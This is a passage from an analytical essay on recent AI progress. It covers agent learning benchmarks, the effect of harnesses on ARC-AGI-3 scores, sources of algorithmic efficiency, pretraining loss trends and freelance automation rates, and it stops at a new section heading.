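An agent on this benchmark works in a folder of files, where it can run its own tests without limit. It can also submit its work to a separate program, which checks it against hidden tests and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. The team ran five models three times on every task, and the table gives their average scores out of 100.

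| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

In one task, GPT-5.5 had to recreate the published analysis of the first gravitational waves detected. It made 224 submissions, and only 27 noticeably improved its best score. The grading program scored each part separately, which showed that the curves for the speed and distance of the two black holes were the weakest part. GPT-5.5 concentrated on those curves for an hour and raised their score from 64 to 89. Over the whole run, its total score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

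Single tasks like this one progress in jumps, with long periods of no improvement. Averaged over all 134 tasks, however, the scores follow a smooth curve, which the team calls log-sigmoid:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent on the task, $S_{\max}$ is the score at which the curve levels off, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the score reaches half of $S_{\max}$, and $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is. If $S_{\max}$ is 60, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is one hour and $\beta$ is 1, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 53 after eight, so each doubling of the time adds less than the one before.

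*EdgeBench* derives the curve from a picture of a task as a network of small parts, in which each solved part makes its neighbours easier to solve. If $x$ is the solved fraction, progress needs both solved parts to build on and unsolved parts to work on, so its rate depends on $x$ times $1-x$. The harder parts also take many times longer to find, so the natural measure of time is its logarithm:

$$\frac{dx}{d\log t} = \beta\,x\,(1-x)$$

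Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid. The derivation assumes that the network has no severe bottlenecks and that the tasks progress at similar speeds, which will not be true of all kinds of work.

The formula fits the scores closely, with a typical error of 0.390 points over all the data. When fitted to only the first six and a half hours, it predicted the remaining scores with a typical error of less than one point, which could help a company decide whether to let an agent keep going. But three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, so the theory behind the formula needs other evidence.

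A rising curve also doesn't prove learning, because the benchmark records the best score so far, which can never fall and which random changes would sometimes raise by chance. The team therefore compared two ways of using 12 hours with Opus 4.8 on 17 of the tasks. One continuous run averaged 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1.

The 6.9-point advantage is too large to be explained by luck alone. But the agent in the continuous run kept its files as well as its experience, so it could finish a half-written program instead of starting over. It is therefore uncertain how much of the gain came from learning. A further test could separate the two effects by giving a fresh agent the old agent's notes but not its files.

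*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It measures how much each model's score rises in two hours on 18 tasks, chosen because models score similarly on their first attempt, about 7 out of 100. The gain was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as for GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved the result, so the faster learning didn't come only from submitting more often.

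This is good evidence that models now make better use of feedback, but the trend covers only seven months and can't continue for long on a scale that ends at 100. A model that starts at 7 and gains 20 points could double its gain only twice before reaching the limit. The measure also mixes learning with general ability, since a better programmer will improve a program more in two hours than a weaker one, even if neither learns anything.

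### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Both teams tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the same summer, so the choice of models can't explain why one found steady improvement and the other found none. At least three differences between their tasks could explain it.

One difference between the two tests was the feedback agents received. The gravitational-wave agent learned which part of its work was weakest, whereas the board-game agents had to work out which objectives counted. A player who finishes with six objectives may not know whether a bad deck, a wasted turn or a missed path kept it from getting more.

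Familiarity probably matters too. A model's training data includes a great deal about programming and physics, which can help the model interpret an error message, but very little about Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI took its July results as evidence that training data still limits what models can do. But *EdgeBench* includes eight games in which agents face unfamiliar situations, and average scores rose on those as well.

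The most important difference may be what an agent keeps from its earlier work. A program that passes 60 tests after two hours will still pass them after three, unless the agent breaks it. In the board game, only the notes and the summarised history carry over to the next playthrough, so an agent can improve only by remembering what it learned.

The two benchmarks also give different results on long contexts. On 42 *EdgeBench* tasks, Opus 4.8 did better with a context window of one million tokens than with 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. In the board game, the same model did 3.4 percentage points worse when it kept a longer history. Perhaps a full record helps the model when it covers the current task but distracts it when it covers old games.

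Many jobs combine both kinds of work. An accountant spends days on one set of books, and needs to use what she learns to do next year's faster. EdgeBench is closer to the first kind of work, and EBR-bench to the second.

### How much does experience add?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures improvement across separate tasks more directly. It gives agents sequences of problems that share a hidden structure, in fields such as programming, sales forecasting, radio monitoring and disease outbreaks. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database where one column is named "vrf" and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher the fewer it makes. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

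Each system attempts the problems twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh each time. The benchmark's gain is the share of the possible improvement that the experience delivered:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

An agent that averages 40 points out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. A strong model gets no credit for what it could already do.

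The table compares ways of keeping experience for the two models the team tested in the most systems. Mem0 picks out memories automatically and retrieves the relevant ones, while ACE maintains a written playbook. Costs are for a full run.

| Model | How it keeps experience | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in context | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.6 |
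| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notepad | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in context | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notepad | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than using systems designed to manage memory. Most of those systems did do worse, but Mem0 matched the full history at the same cost, and the margins of error are several points wide. The full history more clearly outperformed GPT-5.4's own notepad, which lost useful information that the history kept.

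Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often kept early conclusions after feedback had shown they were wrong, or relied too much on the latest problem. All of them failed on the disease questions. Experts had confirmed that the hidden pattern was learnable, but misleading correlations in the data seem to have misled the agents. They did much better at sales forecasting, where Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible gain.

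The sequences contain only tens of problems, which favours keeping the whole history. That wouldn't be possible over six months of work. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test any system that changes its weights, so their results can't show whether one would have done better.

How tasks relate to each other also matters. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on task sequences designed so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures would be useful later, and on ordinary sequences without that guarantee. On the designed sequences, memory systems differed clearly in coding, research and reasoning. On ordinary sequences and new tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse. An agent may therefore gain much less from memory when its jobs are unrelated than when they are variations on the same job.

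Some of the harm comes from applying a lesson where it doesn't belong. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on code repair, with a memory that checked new skills by running them and stored them by task type. Over 27 sequences, its average score was 0.063 higher than that of one shared memory and 0.055 higher than that of an agent that never updated its memory. The shared memory therefore scored slightly lower than the agent that never updated. Sorting the skills fixed the problem without changing the model, though real tasks aren't always labeled by type.

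*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) tested agents that work through five streams of 100 subtasks and write reusable skills after each one. They generally did better than agents that did every subtask in isolation, but the size of the benefit differed substantially between models and fields.

The *Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to ordinary professional work. It has 120 tasks from 89 occupations, and each task has five levels that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's assistant reviews possible upgrades to a computer chip, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets security approval and writes warnings for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and passed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

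Much of the variation in those scores may reflect how capable the agents were at the start rather than what they learned. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist to pass a level, and if it fails the first level, it automatically fails the other four. Feedback and one chance to revise added a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems, but a second attempt can raise an agent's score even if it has learned nothing it could use later.

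### When changing the weights helps

Testing whether weight updates work better than notes requires trying both on the same tasks. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. Two methods only rewrite instructions. GEPA keeps revising the prompt, and ACE keeps a playbook. Two others compress context, and the remaining four change the weights through fine-tuning, self-distillation or reinforcement learning.

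In one experiment, a model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions. GEPA, which rewrites the model's prompt, raised the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Catastrophic forgetting can thus happen in a prompt as well as in a network, because instructions rewritten for one subject no longer suit another. Only self-distillation left the model at or above its starting level in all three subjects. Context compression barely helped the model learn any of them.

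The ranking changed when the model had to replace old facts. Harrington and colleagues used monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 to collect facts that had changed and facts that had not. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation did worse, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

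This is probably because the teacher in this version of self-distillation was the model's own previous version, which protects old skills but also pulls the model back towards old answers. Shenfeld and colleagues had more success teaching models about the disasters of 2025, but those facts added to what the models knew and did not contradict it.

Reinforcement learning handled the changed facts best among the methods that alter weights. Its gains over the untrained model were small, averaging 1.6 points and reaching 6.2 at best, but unlike the other methods, it did not get worse on the unchanged facts as it learned the new ones. Even GEPA's score of 0.24 would be poor for an assistant that had to keep up with the news.

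Reinforcement learning did badly in another experiment, where its rewards were unreliable. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall in the following 30 days. Because so much else affects share prices, a sensible prediction often gets no reward, and training then reinforces the wrong behaviour. With self-distillation, accuracy on future years rose from around 50% to about 62%, although fewer future years remained to test as training went on.

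Notes and weight changes both helped when the model's earlier actions determined the problem it faced next. Agents using a copy of Gmail carried out chains of steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the smaller model on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its rate from zero to 40%, but it still succeeded on only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

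Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these situations. Their evidence supports this well for Qwen3-8B, which they ran without step-by-step reasoning, but it may not be true of much stronger models. The rise in EBR-bench learning scores between July and October suggests that the ability to learn from notes depends heavily on the model. Their finding that different kinds of change call for different methods is more likely to apply to stronger models, because noisy rewards and outdated teachers would mislead a large model too.

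### What the harness adds on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it. People can solve all of the games. GPT-6 Astra's results show how much a frozen model's performance can depend on what its harness preserves between moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested Astra on unpublished games in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context-management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. The table gives the score at each reasoning-effort setting and the cost of each run to the nearest hundred dollars.

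| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

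OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 99.9% score without the standard score beside it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI publishes the highest score from any effort setting, and quoted Stanford researchers who thought that repeated runs under different conditions served the company's marketing. The effort setting matters little on this benchmark, where the Provider Adapter scores lie within 3.2 points of each other, but changing the harness at the same setting shifts the score by 36 to 81 points.

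Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so the difference must come from what it could carry forward. This is strong evidence for Lambert's view that a frozen model can do far more when it has the right context. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

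Astra lost more than a third of the available score when it had only its notes, even though they were unusually good. They used a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules of the game and the next moves. One began "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which recorded the turn, Astra's location, what it was carrying and its direction. Something in the discarded reasoning was useful, and Astra either hadn't written it down or couldn't. ARC Prize changed two things at once, so nobody can tell from these runs how much the preserved reasoning contributed and how much the compaction did.

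Astra also learned the games with little experience. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. Patel considers poor sample efficiency one of the main weaknesses of current AI, and these results are evidence against that view for small games with fixed rules. But they concern learning inside the context window, while his estimate of the gap between people and models compared how much text each needs to learn language.

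These scores don't show that playing one game made Astra better at the next, which continual learning would require even in the broad sense. The games are also far simpler than a job, and their rules and goals never change. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

Comparisons with other leading models are still incomplete. Willison noted that Anthropic's Fable 5 had no published score on ARC-AGI-3 when Astra came out. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses for the models it tests.

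## How much past progress came from architecture, data and computing power

The newest agents learned more from practice than agents released a few months earlier, and their developers have said little about what changed. A developer can improve a model by training it with more computing power or by getting a better result from the same amount. Researchers call the second kind of gain algorithmic efficiency and measure it by how much less computation a developer needs for the same result.

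They count computation in single arithmetic operations. For pretraining, the total is roughly

$$T \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computation needed for a fixed result after $n$ years is

$$T_n = \frac{T_0}{6^n}$$

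A result that took 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴ two years later.

The word "algorithmic" is misleading because this measure also counts better training data. If cleaner text lets a developer reach the same score with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency doubles, just as it would if a better architecture had produced the saving. A high rate of algorithmic progress is therefore not by itself an argument for new architectures.

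### Measuring what computing power can't explain

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to the way economists estimate productivity, which is to take the growth that measured inputs can't explain. In the simplest model,

$$K = A \cdot T$$

where $K$ is an index of capability, $T$ is training computation and $A$ is the state of the algorithms. If $K$ rises 30-fold while $T$ rises fivefold, $A$ must have risen sixfold. Any mistake in $T$ goes straight into $A$.

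In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and co-authors applied a more elaborate version of this method to hundreds of past language models. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement each year. The 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to yearly improvements of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. From 2012 to 2023, the estimated improvement totals about 22,000-fold.

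Ho and another group of co-authors put the rate at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Old and new models seldom take the same tests, so they placed models and tests on a single scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(K-d)}}$$

Here $K$ is the model's capability, $d$ is the test's difficulty and $s$ is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Researchers can then compare two models that took no test in common, as long as scores from other models link their tests.

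Sixfold is close to the fast end of the earlier interval. At 2.7-fold a year, the result that took 10²⁶ operations would still take 1.4 × 10²⁵ after two years, five times as much as at the sixfold rate. The later study measured what models can do, while the earlier one measured how well they predict text, so part of the difference between their estimates may come from better training after pretraining.

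### The transformer's share

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain by putting older components back into a small modern transformer, one at a time, and measuring how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components saved less than half the computation. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so combining the improvements reported in individual papers can badly overstate the total.

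The team then added published estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and designs that use only part of the network for each token. That brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

They found most of the missing progress by training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. To reach a fairly easy target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. The gap widens because the two networks improve at different rates as computation grows. If the part of the error that training can remove falls as $aT^{-\alpha}$ for the LSTM and as $bT^{-\beta}$ for the transformer, the transformer can match an LSTM trained with $T$ operations while using $f$ times less computation, where

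$$f(T) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} T^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

With equal exponents, the advantage is the same at any size. But if $\alpha$ were three quarters of $\beta$, for example, the advantage would grow tenfold each time computation grew 10,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to 2023 computing budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. The gains multiply, so the table's last column compares their logarithms.

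| Change, 2012 to 2023 | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at any size | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second row is the switch to *Chinchilla*'s scaling law. Developers who followed an earlier rule had made their models too big for the amount of text they trained on.

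This is the best historical evidence for pursuing new architectures, since a single new design accounts for most of the gain that the team could explain. It also shows that such designs are rare, since only one appeared in 11 years and the other changes to the network were modest.

The transformer also needed more computing power to produce such large gains. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with only 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress of the period would have come to about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips, would give in a decade. Much of the 352-fold gain therefore depended on architecture and computing power together, and no calculation can divide it fairly between them.

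A very good architecture could therefore look mediocre in a small test, or even worse than the existing one. Google's researchers trained Titans and HOPE from scratch with no more than 1.3 billion weights, so both could be better or worse than their published scores suggest.

The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights. Few people have tried to tune larger LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. Ho's figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the total of 3,360. Better data could account for part of that difference, but the team ran no experiments on data.

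They also found that the rate of progress depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. If a developer trains transformers that use only part of the network for each token, and uses more computation every year, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, which means zero annual progress. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes how fast current methods are improving.

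### Better data since 2019

Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, including pairs from different years, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

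At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of progress made training 12 times as efficient through better data and 3.7 times as efficient through better models. Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data. Because the two gains multiply, it is fairer to compare their logarithms, which attribute about two thirds of the progress to data and about one third to models.

The 2019 training text had about nine billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were searching the whole public web, using programs trained to predict which pages would most improve a model. Improvements to the recipe and the data also had mostly independent effects. Adding the two effects together explained 88% of the variation in scores, so an old network got most of the benefit of new text.

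These results are consistent with Gundlach's because the two studies start in different years. Architecture contributed most to progress measured from 2012, but data did if the count starts in 2019. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the biggest architectural gain had happened before their first year. Gundlach and colleagues also found that removing several of the changes made since 2017 from a modern transformer barely changed how fast its error fell with more computation.

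Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over to the largest models. Careful text selection helps a small network because it has little capacity. A large network can learn from a lot of mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave so little that developers must repeat it many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10 to 1,000 times Patel and Han's budget, in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. But the newest collection was reportedly ten times as efficient, so data can still matter at that size.

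Patel and Han also think that efficiency is the wrong measure of architectural research. As networks grow, training can become unstable and memory can run out. Citing an August 2026 essay by Millidge, they argue that architectural research has helped mainly by removing such obstacles. A change that lets a developer train a network a hundred times larger may save no computing power on a small one, in which case their experiment would not detect its benefit.

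Public improvements in data and models together made training 44 times as efficient over the six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below sixfold. Some of the difference may come from methods companies keep secret, improvements that only help large models, or training after pretraining.

The finding is evidence for investing in data over architecture, but not for getting more out of existing models, because better web text helps only when somebody trains a new model on it. It is also not evidence about scientific datasets, since nearly all of the text came from ordinary web pages.

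### Three years of nearly flat pretraining

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a record of how well the company's models predict text. He describes most other methods in AI as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He measured base models, which have been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning, on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen.

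Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average error per token, which pretraining reduces, so lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. Those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

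OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason before answering. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists comparisons from Anthropic's response to Pachocki beside each model's score on a general index of capability.

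| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any other model in the table but scores well below o3. The loss barely changed across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A better architecture or better pretraining text would normally lower the loss, so neither is likely to explain much of these gains.

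This matches the timing of the wider trend. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at roughly the time that reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning arrived. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread, that only OpenAI's models sped up then. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, which many people attributed to AI helping with research. Nostalgebraist argues that the simpler explanation may be that Anthropic scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning a year later.

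In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much improvement happens outside pretraining. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's capability from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, a measure of how well the base model predicts text. Among models that predict text equally well, capability rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (with a margin of error from 35% to 75%) came without better text prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that the leading companies' private models follow the same pattern.

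This period gives little support to either side of the argument. Developers trained ordinary transformers in a new way, which required new models but no known change of architecture.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's pretraining then began to improve more quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, they would have expected the decline to slow. METR's estimates of the speedup range from four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

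The sudden drop may reflect OpenAI catching up rather than a breakthrough. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. When it fixed the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use the computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. On this account, the long flat stretch before the drop also makes it look steeper.

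Anthropic's curve gives some support to this, since its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, which METR thinks may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable.

Part of the drop could also come from the measurement. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. Newer models may also train on more code, which would improve their results on a test made of code. Ivanov's results suggest that this matters little, because the open models he examined ranked similarly on code, web pages and other text.

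The loss curve bent sharply in 2026, but two broad indices of capability have no matching break. Techkoll describes a research note of 5 December in which METR researchers offer a possible explanation. They suggest that models also differ in how much use they make of extra tokens when they reason. If OpenAI relied on longer reasoning until 2025 and on better prediction in 2026, total capability could have risen steadily even as the loss curve bent.

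Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation along the bottom instead of dates. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from bigger training runs and how much from efficiency.

### Anthropic's smaller training runs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released by Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that people often overestimate the figure and that many models used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

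*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

Kaplan's statement affects earlier estimates of algorithmic progress because outside researchers had to guess how much computation each Claude model took. If their guesses for the newest models were three times too high, then in the formula $K = A \cdot T$ they attributed to computing power a threefold gain that came from algorithms. Algorithmic progress would then have been faster than they thought, at least at Anthropic.

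But a company's own figure for algorithmic progress can still partly reflect larger budgets. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead used the new methods with the 2025 budget, matching the resulting model with the old methods might take only 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. The two figures differ because the new methods work better at larger scales. Davidson guesses that the difference is small when a company measures its progress every few months, because budgets don't grow much in that time. It can be enormous over a decade, as with the transformer.

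Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his claim about algorithms, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods, and the benefits of some methods only appear in large experiments.

### What the companies haven't disclosed

The largest gap in the record is what the recent algorithmic progress consisted of. Kaplan's statement would be true whether Anthropic had found a better architecture, better training text or a better way to do reinforcement learning. OpenAI's curve would look the same whether the gains came from architecture or training text, and reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work, such as deciding how much code to put in the training text, but he is guessing too.

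Either company could find out with an experiment like Patel and Han's. The company would train last year's network on this year's data, and this year's network on last year's data, at several sizes up to a large one. Both companies may have done this privately, and they have commercial reasons not to publish the results.

Even a complete account of past progress would be a weak guide to the next source of progress. In 2016, Greff and co-authors found that many variations on the LSTM brought little benefit. Someone who extrapolated from that result would have given up on architecture a year before the transformer appeared. Similarly, the record of language models up to 2023 would have made reinforcement learning seem unimportant. Data, by contrast, could contribute less than it did in the past, since the public web is finite and Patel and Han didn't test whether model-written text can replace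 it.

The record is least informative about continual learning in the narrow sense, where a model keeps changing its weights while in use. The measurements in all these studies come from models that had finished training, so they provide no evidence about what a model might gain from such learning.

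## What models that do not learn after release have achieved at work

Most customers care more about whether a model can do a job than about how efficiently its developer trained it. During 2026, frozen models became much better at paid work. The clearest measurements come from freelancing, where a client hands over a brief and pays for a finished product.

### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 240 projects that professionals had already completed. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. In one project, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only a voiceover. In another, the client supplies a scanned plan, photographs and measurements of a home, and wants a clean floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The median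 project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An agent gets the same brief and files that the professional received. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, with no credit for work that is nearly good enough. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

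The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) covered an update in July, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported the highest score so far.

| Model | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
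| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

None of these models changes its weights with use, so the rate rose more than 16-fold without continual learning in that narrow sense. This counts against the claim that such gains require continual learning. But the rise also came with new models, which counts against the claim that the 2025 models were already good enough and people just weren't using them well.

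Better harnesses probably explain part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, for the July update, agents ran on a computer with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours for each project. They also worked with a critic, a separate agent that inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Agents tend to overrate their own work, and the critic improved the results.

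The center didn't publish new scores for the older models in this harness, so its figures don't show how much each cause contributed. But GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all had the improved set-up, and Fable 5 still scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project, compared with $50 for the others, mainly because its tokens cost more.

A one-off commission is also the kind of work where learning on the job matters least. The brief and files contain what the freelancer needs to know, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with other people. An agent could complete every project in the index and still fail to learn Patel's audience over six months, as he complained an assistant should.

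### Rewriting Bun

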